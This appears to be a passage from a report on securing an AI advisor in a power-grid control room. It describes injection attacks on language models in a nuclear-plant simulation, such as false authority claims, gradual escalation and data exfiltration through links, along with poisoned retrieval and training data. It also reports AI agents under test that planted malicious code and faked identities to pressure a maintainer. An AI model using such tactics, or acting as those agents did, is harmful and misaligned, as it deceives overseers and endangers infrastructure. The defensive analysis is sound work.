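The closest test to a grid control room is *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a text-based simulation of a nuclear plant. Language models fill all five operating roles, from the senior reactor operator to an independent safety adviser.

Attackers could write as an outsider such as a regulator, pose as a manager or maintenance worker, send supplier documents, or speak through a compromised assistant the team consulted. Each session allowed up to ten messages. After each one, the attacker received a short summary of its effect and could adjust the next. An attack succeeded if the plant lost one of six critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the core. The simulator determined this from the plant's condition, without using a language model as a judge.

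In one experiment, an attacking model wrote new messages for each of the two models being tested. In another, the researchers replayed 149 recorded sessions against four models.

| Model in all five roles | Sessions lost to new attacks | Sessions lost to replayed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 23.7% | 11.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 8.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Not tested | 12.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | Not tested | 11.4% |

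Haiku did worse than GPT-5.4 mini against new attacks but better against the recordings, so a ranking based on recorded attacks alone would have been misleading. Of the 149 recorded sessions, 50 defeated at least one model and none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues point out that a panel in which any model could veto an action would have blocked all 50. They call this an upper bound, since a real attacker could adapt to the panel. They didn't measure how many useful actions the panel would also block.

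False claims of authority were the most effective family of new attacks, succeeding in 37.8% of sessions against GPT-5.4 mini and 54.2% against Haiku. Building up gradually to a harmful request within one session succeeded more often, in 43.8% and 56.2% of sessions.

Lee and colleagues also tested ten protective layers, including a check of each sender's signature and a rule that actions must cite a procedure. With all ten turned on, the success rate of new attacks fell from 27.1% to 20.2% for GPT-5.4 mini but rose from 36.4% to 38.5% for Haiku. This may be because the layers check structured requests, and Haiku put more of its harmful output in ordinary prose.

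Adding the safety adviser had a similarly uneven effect. In one configuration with all the layers on, GPT-5.4 mini's losses fell from 15 of 72 sessions to one, while Haiku's rose from 24 to 31. The rise could be due to chance, because the researchers ran each model with only one random seed. Even so, a utility has good reason not to treat a second language model as a consistent safeguard.

These percentages aren't estimates of the risk from an advisor, because the models were small and ran the plant themselves, and the "human" who approved high-impact actions was a simple program. A real operator can phone the manager who supposedly sent a message, but an operator who reads only the advisor's recommendation may never see the message that produced it.

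The tactics that worked are likely to carry over better than the rates. An advisor that reads a whole shift's logs could encounter a false claim of authority spread over several entries, none of which looks suspicious alone. The finding about prose applies to the invented centre because its typed advice includes an explanation in ordinary text. The broker should reject any explanation that names a breaker or line missing from the checked fields, because otherwise an instruction such as "open line 8" could reach the operator without a study.

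### Defences outside the model

Controlling who can write to a source stops the attack before it reaches the model. In the work-order case, contractors would add comments to a separate field that the advisor's search ignores. However, a crew's comment may contain the one fact the operator needs, and the operator would then have to open the order to find it.

Signed procedures let the broker refuse any text that someone changed after a manager approved it, just as it rejects altered batches of measurements. The signature proves who approved the text but not that the text is true, because a planner who overlooks a malicious comment will sign it along with the rest.

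Evidence for these two defences is thin. *NRT-Bench* included signature checks but reported results only with all ten layers on or off, so the results don't show how much the signatures contributed. The case for signatures therefore rests on their design, which prevents an intruder without the key from producing a valid one.

A stronger design prevents untrusted text from choosing tools. The broker first gives the model only the operator's question and asks for a list of steps. For line 7, the steps might be to read the line's status, find the work order and study the effect of opening the line. The broker then locks the list. A separate run of the model, with no access to tools, reads the work order and may return only certain values, such as a start time. The comment can no longer cause a study of line 8.

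David C traces this approach to design papers from 2025 and adds the rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a Microsoft system, FIDES, that tracks where information came from to block injections deterministically, but the article gives no test results. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke works this way, so their results aren't evidence against it.

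The design has two limits. The advisor can't add a useful study after reading something unexpected. Also, if the operator asks which line the crew needs, the answer has to come from the work order, so a tampered value can still mislead the operator.

Restricting answers to cited records helps with that. The broker can require a record for every factual claim and fill in the value itself, as the governance layer of Mylonas and colleagues does for numbers. It accepts only SCADA data for a line's status. This catches the false claim about line 7 unless the attacker has also falsified the measurements.

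A genuine citation can still be irrelevant. In *NRT-Bench*, attackers who cited emergency procedures out of context succeeded in 14.1% of sessions against GPT-5.4 mini and 15.9% against Haiku. The broker should therefore also check that the cited procedure covers the equipment and the current situation. This is easier if each procedure has fixed fields for the equipment and situations it covers.

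| Defence | What can get past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Control over who writes sources | A stolen login with editing rights | Useful comments go missing |
| Signed procedures | False text that someone approved | Managing keys and re-signing every revision |
| Markers and training | Attacks designed for that model | Little, once the model is chosen |
| Fixed steps, with untrusted text kept from tools | False values in permitted fields | Less flexible answers |
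| Filters | Attacks worded like ordinary work | False alarms on real procedures |
| Answers restricted to cited records | A genuine record that doesn't apply | Some questions get no answer |

The invented centre should begin with write permissions, fixed steps and cited records, since none of them depends on how well the model resists a cleverly worded comment. Xia's injected note also supports this order, because it led models to make unsafe approvals even though they could read independent meters. David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts. The invented centre should send its security staff every request that the broker blocks, along with the text the model had just read.

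### Poisoned documents and training data

An attacker who poisons a retrieval database can affect many answers, whereas instructions hidden in a work order affect only answers about that job. This kind of database splits documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A search returns the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question.

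Suppose the database holds 40,000 passages and the search returns five. A false passage that closely matches a common question makes up 0.0025% of the database, but it can be one of the five passages the model receives. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to look for it. The utility can rebuild the database from signed originals and compare the result with the version in use. The advisor's own answers should stay out of the database, because a wrong answer stored there could become a source for later ones.

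Poisoned training data is harder to remove. Some control-room tools, including the laboratory's alarm assistant, use a model that has been fine-tuned, or given extra training on examples of the work. If an attacker adds false examples in which operators dismiss a certain alarm as a faulty sensor, the model may learn to do the same. Deleting the examples afterwards doesn't change the trained model, so somebody has to retrain it or return to an earlier version.

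CISA and its partners warn that training data can be poisoned intentionally or by accident, and ask operators of critical infrastructure to control who can view and change it. Accidental poisoning may well be more common. If last year's logs contain a month of false alarms from a broken sensor, a model trained on them could learn to discount that alarm even after the sensor is repaired.

The invented centre can avoid much of this risk by supplying its records through search, where engineers can correct them, instead of training a model on them. If it does fine-tune a model, it should keep a fingerprinted copy of the exact training set and the previous model. It also needs test questions that the training team never sees, including questions about the alarms an attacker would most like operators to ignore.

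### Leaks through answers and links

Prompt injection can also make an advisor leak information. An attacker can plant an instruction that makes the advisor write a link to the attacker's site, with the data included in the web address after the site's name. If a program opens the address, or automatically loads an image from it, the attacker receives the data. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an injection extract data without any action by the user.

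The one-way gateway doesn't prevent this, because the advisor and its copy of the grid model are on the outer side. The advisor's network in the invented centre should have no route to the internet, and the advisor's display should show only plain text, without links or pictures.

The nightly report needs the same treatment because planners open it on office computers with internet access, where a link that was harmless on the operator's screen would work. The program that produces the report should remove every address and build the file from approved fields.

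Data also leaks through ordinary answers. Each call to read_points can return 500 measurements, and each question allows eight calls, so one question can collect 4,000 measurements and five can cover all 20,000 points. An operator has little use for such a list, but someone with a stolen login might want it. The broker should limit how much each user can retrieve per day as well as per question, and it should never return the full grid model.

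## Helping operators check advice independently

If an operator opens every breaker the advisor recommends, whoever controls the advice also controls the breakers, with a delay of a few minutes. The operator can prevent this only by recognising and refusing wrong advice, which requires comparing the advice with information the advisor didn't supply.

### How often people follow wrong advice

The definition of automation bias in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes discounting information that contradicts the automated output. An operator who opens a breaker because the advisor wrongly recommended it commits an error of commission, while one who misses an alarm because the advisor's summary left it out commits an error of omission.

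The clearest measurement comes from medicine, where Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had radiologists rate breast X-rays with the help of suggestions (*Automation Bias in Mammography*). The 27 radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for those with moderate experience and from 79.7% to 19.8% for beginners.

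An intruder could build trust in the same way, by leaving the advisor alone for months and then falsifying one recommendation.

Other experts were better at resisting wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample before seeing AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they then abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one. The advice was right in some of the 560, so the share of wrong advice they followed must be higher. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the U.S. military academy, with the general public on an identification task. The cadets switched to wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public, but the two groups differ in too many ways to credit the cadets' training alone.

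*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers an explanation for some of this spread. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task, while experts doing their usual kind of work showed much weaker bias or none. That is encouraging for control rooms, although the radiologists showed bias despite being experts.

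Errors of omission may be harder to notice. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the AI sometimes failed to flag a cancer. In those cases, the median share of cancers readers found fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less. An operator who reads an alarm summary may likewise never look at an alarm the summary omits.

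The earlier comparison between an operator and a gate with badly wrong line ratings depended on whether operators would accept more than 30% of unsafe advice. The radiologists' results suggest they might, but the pathologists' results suggest they might not, so a utility will have to measure how often its own operators accept unsafe advice.

### What happened when a grid operator used a recommender

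There is little evidence from control rooms. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* summarizes work by CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, and includes a survey of 109 participants from 26 countries, 58 of them system operators. The survey covered uses of AI and barriers to it but did not test whether anyone follows bad advice. The summary's concern about over-reliance comes from the World Economic Forum's work on financial markets.

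In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) used a replica control room to test ACAT, a neural network that recommends fixes for problems found by contingency analysis. The pilot had one participant, so it can reveal problems but not how common they are.

He worked through seven simulated scenarios with and without the tool, and was slower with it in four. In one of these, he took almost twice as long but changed the grid only about half as much, as measured by a score that counts switched equipment and shifted generation. Although the tool had helped, he trusted it less than the written procedures in that scenario and most of the others. He ran extra checks on its advice.

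The operator had reasons to distrust ACAT. It identified equipment by bus number instead of substation name, so he had to translate each recommendation before he could assess it. It also recommended disconnecting customers too often, while he solved every scenario without disconnecting any. He was in more danger of ignoring good advice than of following bad advice. With a polished advisor that is nearly always right, the greater danger would be that operators follow its bad advice.

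On a study console, he found a set of actions that cleared every violation. He left out one of them on the simulated live console because he was confident he didn't need it, and violations remained. A check is valid only for the exact actions the operator tested.

### How operators recognise a situation

*Digital Twin + AI* (Choi, Jain and Zhang, 2024) bases its account of control-room decisions partly on the psychologist Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model. In this model, experienced people recognise a situation as a familiar type, recall a response that usually works, imagine how it would play out, and act if they foresee no problem. They seldom compare a list of options.

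Wenskovitch and colleagues give an example of what follows recognition. Contingency analysis predicts that losing one line would drop the voltage at a substation to 80% of normal. The operator traces the problem to a large load with no voltage support nearby, then asks in turn whether the voltage is below 92%, whether a nearby capacitor could raise it, and whether there is a generator that can start. The operator considers disconnecting customers only when these options run out.

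Choi and colleagues set out a sequence in which the operator reads the data, interprets them, works out why they are abnormal and considers what will happen if nothing changes, all before any recommendation. An advisor that starts with "open breaker 2107" makes it easier for the operator to skip those steps. False advice is most dangerous when it fits a familiar pattern, because the operator then mistakes the situation the attacker has invented for one they know.

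For work that isn't urgent, the operator should therefore note a diagnosis and a preferred action before the advisor shows its own, so that the operator has something to compare with the advice. The pathologists also recorded their own estimates first, and they did better than the radiologists, but the experiments differ too much to prove that this was the reason.

### What the screen should show

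People check less when checking is hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. The advisor's display should make a comparison with the ordinary display quick and make blind agreement no quicker:

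- Numbers come from the source systems, and the model writes none of them. The broker fills them in, much as the software of Mylonas and colleagues does. A misquoted reading in a fluent sentence looks exactly like a correct one. Equipment names should also match the ordinary display, to spare operators the translation that slowed ACAT's user.
- Each value carries the time of its measurement as well as the time of the answer. Without it, an operator who sees 130 megawatts on one screen and 140 on the other can't tell a stale reading from a false one.
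- Each statement carries its provenance, the record of the sensors, channels and documents that it depends on. Two supporting facts may trace back to the same substation controller, in which case the operator has one piece of evidence.
- Disagreement stays visible. If two sources give 130 and 160 megawatts, the screen shows both and the difference. An average of 145 would hide the problem. An alarm summary also needs a count made by ordinary software, such as "36 of 38 alarms summarised", with the other two listed below it.
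- Text from the model has a distinct background and label, which also appear on printouts. The operator can then tell a measured fact from an interpretation. The label alone won't make anyone check, as the experiment with labelled suggestions showed.
- No button turns advice into a command, as the third requirement already demands. Using the ordinary display also makes the operator look at the live grid before acting.

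Some designs let operators apply the AI's advice directly from the software. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023), the operator reviews a set of suggestions and confirms the best one, and the software applies it to the live grid. The suggestions arrive in under three seconds, and accepting one could take a single click, while checking it properly takes minutes. GridOptions is safer in this respect because it is a standalone tool and operators keep full control. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes it as one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a real control room. It offers several plans for relieving overloaded lines within the next 24 hours, and choosing among them may also demand more thought than answering yes or no.

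Explanations don't reliably help operators check advice, because a language model can write a convincing one whether the advice is right or wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explaining AI advice doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increases trust in wrong advice.

In a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) press release, Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output. That may suit an image classifier, but a language model's confidence figure for its own output is another unsupported number. The margin to the physical limit, such as "255 of 300 megawatts", would be more useful because the operator can check it.

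### Checking one breaker recommendation

Lines 21 and 22 run in parallel from the invented control centre's grid to a neighbouring utility, and each has a limit of 300 megawatts. The advisor reports a damaged insulator on line 21 and recommends opening breaker 2107 to take the line out of service. Its screen shows 130 megawatts on line 21 and 125 on line 22, with a predicted 255 on line 22 after the breaker opens.

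The operator makes five checks. The times and the 10-megawatt tolerance are examples.

| Question | Where the operator looks | Time | Refuse if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a real problem? | The alarm list on the ordinary display, and the crew's original report | 30 seconds | Only the advisor mentions the damage |
| Is this the right breaker, and what are the flows now? | The ordinary operator display | 30 seconds | The name doesn't match, or a flow differs by more than 10 megawatts |
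| Are the flows real? | A call to the neighbour's control room, which reads out its own meters on both lines | 90 seconds | A reading differs by more than 10 megawatts, or the two add up to more than 300 |
| What would the action do? | A study on the EMS, with exactly this breaker open | 90 seconds | A line exceeds its limit, or the study finds no solution |
| Is anyone at work there? | Maintenance tags on the ordinary display, and a radio call to the crew | 60 seconds | A tag or a crew member contradicts the advice |

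Suppose the neighbour reads out 131 and 124 megawatts, and the other checks agree. The EMS study also includes a warning that if line 22 then failed, the grid would lose its whole connection to the neighbour. The operator has to decide whether to accept that risk until a crew has repaired the insulator. If so, the operator selects breaker 2107 on the ordinary display, reads its name aloud and confirms. The flow on line 21 should fall to zero and the flow on line 22 should rise to about 255 megawatts. If either flow doesn't change as expected, the operator investigates before taking another step.

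Now suppose an attacker has falsified the measurements at the centre's end of both lines. The advisor, the ordinary display and the EMS study agree because they all use the same SCADA readings. The neighbour reads out 155 and 160 megawatts. Opening line 21 would put 315 megawatts on line 22, so the operator refuses to open it and reports a possible attack.

The phone call is the only one of the five checks that reveals this attack, and it works only if there is an independent meter at the other end. The EMS study and the ordinary display are still worth the two minutes, because they expose an intruder who has altered only the advisor's copy of the data. The call adds little work, since the neighbour needs to know about the switching anyway. The operator should take the phone number from the utility's own directory, never from the advisor's screen.

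Whatever the readings show, an operator should also refuse a recommendation they can't explain to a colleague without quoting the advisor. The same applies to advice that gives a reason to skip a check, such as a claim that a manager has already approved the action. False claims of authority were among the most effective tactics against the language models in *NRT-Bench*.

Refusing is also risky, because if the insulator really is failing, a delay could turn a planned outage into a short circuit. The refusal should therefore lead to a defined next step, usually the written procedure for damaged equipment, so that the operator doesn't feel pressure to accept doubtful advice for lack of an alternative.

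### When the grid can't wait

These checks take five minutes, and issuing the command takes one. The advisor itself may need a minute to answer, which makes seven.

In the operations manual that Wenskovitch and colleagues gave their participant, the operator had 15 minutes to act if contingency analysis predicted a voltage below 92% of normal, and 30 minutes if it predicted one above 110%. Seven minutes fits within both limits, and even under the 15-minute limit, an operator who refuses the advice still has eight or nine minutes to find another solution.

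If a line can carry its overload for only three minutes, the operator doesn't have time to check switching advice before acting on it. Two people could divide the checks, with one using the screens while the other makes the calls. That would cut the checking time to two and a half minutes, but the whole sequence would still take four and a half. The operator should instead follow a procedure that engineers tested in advance. The broker can enforce this by withholding switching advice whenever less than seven minutes remain, while still letting the advisor explain alarms.

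Checks tend to fail in a crisis. Some utilities will still find this rule frustrating, because that is when operators most want help. In the hardest ACAT scenario, the contingency analysis program couldn't find a solution, so the participant had only the written procedures and, in one of his two attempts, the recommender. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't change how often experts gave way to wrong advice, but their estimates were further from the truth when they did.

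### People who supervise a system that is usually right

Operators may stop carrying out these checks after a year of good advice, and research supports this concern. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review that draws on studies of pilots, finds that people can't sustain effective attention for hours while they wait for rare, unpredictable faults. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, both experts and novices are more likely to miss failures when a system is highly reliable. In one experiment it cites, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

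Operators need help staying alert for dangerous advice because they might see it so rarely. Suppose the advisor makes 10 switching recommendations a day and one in 1,000 is dangerously wrong. The control room would then receive a dangerous recommendation every 100 days on average. If 10 operators share the work equally, each would see one about every 1,000 days, or nearly three years.

Training with seeded errors exposes operators to bad advice more often. Trainers insert false recommendations into simulator sessions without saying which ones are false. One a month would give each operator about 33 in those 1,000 days. The utility could also measure how often its own operators accept false recommendations, which none of the medical studies can show. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) compared people running a simulated formaldehyde plant with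 and without a box of AI suggestions. A utility could adapt this set-up by having a trainer make some of the suggestions wrong.

The seeded errors should be more frequent in difficult cases. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of advice on avoiding ship collisions, made its automation fail more often on harder problems for the sake of realism. Trainers should keep false recommendations off the live advisor, since an operator might act on one before anyone could intervene.

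Operators may still behave better in a simulator, where they expect tricks. There is also little evidence that the effects of such training last. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes a pilot exercise for medical students, notes that little research has evaluated automation bias at that stage of training.

Review by a second operator works best if that operator doesn't see the advice first. Suppose each of two operators would accept 30% of wrong recommendations. If their errors are independent, both would accept only 9%. If the second operator reads the same recommendation and hears a trusted colleague endorse it, the share accepted by both could stay close to 30%. The reviewer should therefore start from the ordinary display and the problem, and propose an action before comparing it with the advice. This takes a second qualified person away from other work, so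 a small control centre might reserve it for actions that could disconnect customers or endanger a crew.

Operators who regularly solve problems without the advisor keep the knowledge they need to recognize wrong advice, although this practice doesn't catch any particular error. A utility could turn the advisor off for one shift in five, which would also show whether decisions are slower or worse without it. But the utility would lose a fifth of the advisor's benefit, and operators would resent the rule if the advisor is good.

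Seeded errors are the best place to start, because they show whether the other measures are working. Making operators accountable is easier, and Dratsch suggests in the RSNA release that feeling accountable can reduce automation bias. But blaming an operator who had 90 seconds to decide and three screens showing the same thing wouldn't protect the next power line.

Before installing the advisor, the hypothetical control centre should set a limit on how often operators may accept bad advice planted to test them. If they accept more than, say, one in 20 dangerous recommendations, the centre should switch off recommendations about breakers until the results improve, but leave the alarm explanations on.

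## Judging whether the advisor raises overall cyber risk

Even if operators refuse most bad advice, the advisor brings new machines, accounts and suppliers into the utility. The third requirement is that adding the advisor must not raise the control system's overall cyber risk. To judge this, the utility compares two versions of the same control room over the same year, one with the advisor and one without, and counts the same harms in both.

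For the invented control centre, a harm is a cyberattack that cuts power to customers, damages major equipment or injures someone. A separate safety assessment should cover mistakes the advisor makes without an attacker and any help it gives during storms. Otherwise, faster storm recovery could hide a rise in cyber risk.

CISA and its partners use NIST's definition of risk, which combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. But they define AI risk as the probability that integrating AI will cause harm. A utility that counted only that probability would leave out any attacks the advisor helps to stop.

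The version without the advisor also has to be realistic. The invented centre plans to install independent meters on its busiest lines and could do so without buying an advisor, so both versions should include the meters. The agencies advise utilities to consider whether an established tool would do the job before choosing a more complex AI system. If a simple program that groups alarms would prevent most missed alarms, the assessment should count only the additional ones the advisor would prevent as its benefit.

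### What the advisor adds and what it may reduce

In the invented centre, the advisor adds:

- **Machines.** Most of the new equipment is outside the control network, but the source server and sending proxy are inside it.
- **Suppliers and update channels.** Each supplier can deliver a faulty or malicious update, and some will want remote access.
- **Model files.** These are large files from outside the utility that nobody can check by reading them.
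- **Concentrated grid data.** The agencies warn that attackers can use centralised operational data to plan more targeted damage.
- **Dependence.** Operators who have lost practice may respond more slowly if an attacker disables the advisor.

The advisor may help staff miss fewer alarms and diagnose problems faster. At the Polish heat plant, staff initially blamed a contractor for the stopped turbine. An advisor that linked the stoppage to unusual logins might have helped them see the mistake sooner.

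Direct evidence for this benefit is scarce. PNNL (2026) reports that researchers used its AI tool ALOHA to defend a simulated water plant against an attack of more than 100 steps. The work took three hours, whereas reconstructing such an attack typically takes weeks. But ALOHA helps security staff prepare for attacks, and a utility could use it without putting an advisor in the control room.

### An illustrative calculation

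All the probabilities here are invented, and they cover one year:

1. Without the advisor, the chance of harm from a cyberattack is 1%.
2. The chance that an intruder takes over the advisor is 5%.
3. With a two-way link, 10% of these intruders reach the control system and cause harm. This adds 5% × 10% = 0.5%, for a total of about 1.5%.
4. With a one-way link, no intruder gets through, but 5% of takeovers still mislead operators into a harmful action. This adds 5% × 5% = 0.25%, for a total of about 1.25%.
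5. If the advisor also prevents a quarter of the original harm, the total is 0.75% + 0.25% = 1.0%, the same as without the advisor.

The figure for the two-way link is generous because it leaves out misled operators. Including them would bring the total to about 1.75%.

The one-way link removes the most dangerous route, but under these assumptions it doesn't meet the third requirement by itself. The advisor also has to prevent some attacks that would otherwise succeed. The general formula is:

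risk with the advisor = B(1 − r) + c × h

Here B is the risk without the advisor, r is the share of that risk the advisor prevents, c is the chance of a takeover, and h is the share of takeovers that lead to harm. The advisor leaves overall risk unchanged when r = c × h ÷ B. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time for the one-way link.

| Assumption changed | Total risk if the advisor prevents nothing | Share of the original risk it must prevent to break even |
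|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 25% |
| Chance of takeover is 2% | 1.10% | 10% |
| Chance of takeover is 10% | 1.50% | 50% |
| 1% of takeovers lead to harm | 1.05% | 5% |
| 20% of takeovers lead to harm | 2.00% | 100% |
| Original risk is 0.5% | 0.75% | 50% |
| Original risk is 2% | 2.25% | 12.5% |

An advisor is harder to justify in a well-protected control room because there is less risk to reduce. If the original risk were 0.2%, the advisor would have to prevent 125% of it, which is impossible.

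The share of takeovers that lead to harm depends heavily on how the centre responds to bad advice. Suppose operators accept one in 20 dangerous recommendations, the limit suggested for seeded errors, and each acceptance causes harm. An intruder who can make ten independent attempts has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, which brings the total risk to about 3%. If the centre switches the advisor off after the first refusal, the intruder's chance stays at 5%. A refused recommendation should therefore stop all switching advice until someone finds the cause.

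### Why the result can't prove safety

Nobody knows these probabilities well. If the chance of a takeover could be between 2% and 10%, and the share of takeovers leading to harm between 1% and 20%, the added risk could be between 0.02% and 2%, a hundredfold range.

Operating experience also won't settle whether the advisor raises cyber risk. A control room with a 1% annual risk of harm has a 90% chance of going ten years without any, and one with a 2% risk has an 82% chance, so a utility learns little about which risk it faces from ten years without harm. To show with 95% confidence that the annual risk is below 1%, it would need about 300 years without harm under unchanging conditions.

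Conditions change because attackers choose their targets. If someone publishes a flaw in the advisor's software, a takeover could go from unlikely to probable within a week. The calculation also treats the advisor as equally helpful against all attackers. An attacker who falsifies measurements before they reach the gateway may deceive both the advisor and the operators, so the advisor may help least against the most capable attackers.

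Probabilities also leave out the size of the harm. Suppose a misled operator cuts off 20,000 customers for two hours, or 40,000 customer-hours, while an intruder in the control system cuts off 500,000 for six hours, or 3 million customer-hours. Multiplying each loss by its added probability gives an average annual loss of 100 customer-hours for the one-way link and 15,000 for the two-way link. The two-way link's average loss is 150 times as large, although its added probability is only twice as large. The estimate for the one-way link may be too low, since opening the wrong line could start a larger blackout.

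The calculation still helps identify the assumptions that matter most. In this example, the utility would learn more by measuring how often operators accept bad advice than by refining its estimate of the original risk.

### Methods that start from the damage

Consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering, a method from the U.S. Idaho National Laboratory, relies much less on probabilities. Engineers assume that a skilled and determined attacker will eventually get in. They identify the few events the utility could not tolerate. For each one, they map the equipment, people and suppliers involved and work out how an attacker could cause it. They then change the design to prevent the event or limit the damage, preferably by physical means.

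For the invented centre, one intolerable event is an attacker opening breakers at all 60 substations. The one-way gateway prevents an attacker from doing this through the advisor's data link, but the engineers must still examine every other route, including the sending proxy inside the control network.

Part 3-2 of IEC 62443 sets out a risk assessment that uses likelihood but doesn't require precise percentages. The utility first considers the worst outcome without defences and compares it with the risk it is willing to tolerate. It divides the system into zones and conduits, then examines the threats, weaknesses and consequences for each. If the remaining risk is too high, the utility adds defences and assesses the risk again.

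Many assessors rate likelihood in words such as "unlikely" or "possible". This avoids false precision, but two assessors can mean different things by "unlikely", and small changes can go unrecorded. If an advisor raised the likelihood from 1.0% to 1.25%, the risk would grow by a quarter, but the rating would usually stay the same.

Neither method measures how many attacks the advisor would help stop. The invented centre should therefore use the consequence-driven method to rule out unacceptable designs, IEC 62443 to set the protection for each zone, and the rough calculation to estimate how much benefit the advisor must show.

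### Supplier checks, inventories and vendor access

NERC's supply-chain standard, CIP-013, requires utilities to plan for supplier risks to their high- and medium-impact systems. The plan covers notices of security incidents and known flaws, checks that software is genuine, and control of suppliers' remote access. An advisor raises further questions, and the nine agencies list several that a utility should settle in the contract:

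- Which AI features does the product contain, and where does the model run?
- Can it work on the utility's premises without a continuous internet connection?
- May the supplier train models on the utility's data?
- Can the utility switch the AI features off?
- Will the supplier tell the utility if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice?

An ordinary flaw notice might not cover improper advice. If a supplier found that its model misread the breaker codes from one brand of relay, an operator would need to know, even though the software might contain no security flaw.

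The agencies also point out that some OT devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection. A routine equipment purchase could therefore add an AI function that nobody has assessed. The utility should ask these questions about every OT purchase, even if the supplier doesn't describe the product as AI.

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product. When someone announces a flaw in a component, the utility can check the list to see whether it is affected. The agencies say the minimum contents are the same for AI software as for any other software. For the advisor, the invented centre should also record the model's version, file format and fingerprint, any fine-tuning data, the standing instructions and the document collections. The agencies also recommend listing the systems that rely on the AI, so the utility knows what switching it off would affect.

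An inventory can't show that a component is safe. In *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, Dunton (2026) reports that AI agents under test tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer to approve the code. If such an attempt succeeded, the inventory would list the altered component under its usual name.

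Model files need similar care because some formats, including Python's pickle, can contain code that runs when a program loads the file. Others, such as safetensors, store the model's numbers without executable code. A matching fingerprint shows that the utility has the file the supplier published, but the supplier may have published a compromised one. The centre should accept only formats without executable code and open each new file on an isolated machine first.

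The supply-chain risk that the gateway can't remove is a malicious update to the sending proxy. If the chance of such an update were 0.5% a year, and 20% of them led to harm, they would add 0.1 percentage points to the earlier total, raising it from 1.25% to 1.35%. The proxy should therefore run a small program that rarely changes, and the AI supplier should have no software inside the control network.

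The agencies recommend routing new remote connections through the utility's existing, approved entry point. The invented centre should instead keep the advisor's separate remote-access server and apply the same approval rules to it. Utility staff should open each session for a named technician, record it and be able to end it at once.

### What AI has changed for attackers

A risk assessment from 2025 probably underestimates how easily an intruder could take over the advisor, because AI models have since become better at carrying out cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can complete entire attacks on simulated networks, called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small company network. It failed Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems,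 but AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was weak at attacking OT.

The caution was justified, because AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model completed two cyber ranges, Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Both ranges were easier than a real attack, because the networks were undefended and the model started with access to them.

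AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished (*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security (*AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, 2026).

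Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates a commercial research company, not a power grid. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team watched the network or responded. A router error also gave the models more access than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

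Monitoring may still catch such an attacker. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier evaluation, found that GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on tests of evading detection, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. The gain was much larger for finding and exploiting flaws, where the score rose from 85% to 100%. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

In the test closest to a control room, the consulting company Booz Allen used real industrial equipment to set up a laboratory version of a factory, with controllers, a SCADA platform and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that AI models achieved all eight attack objectives. In one run, they went from breaking through the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

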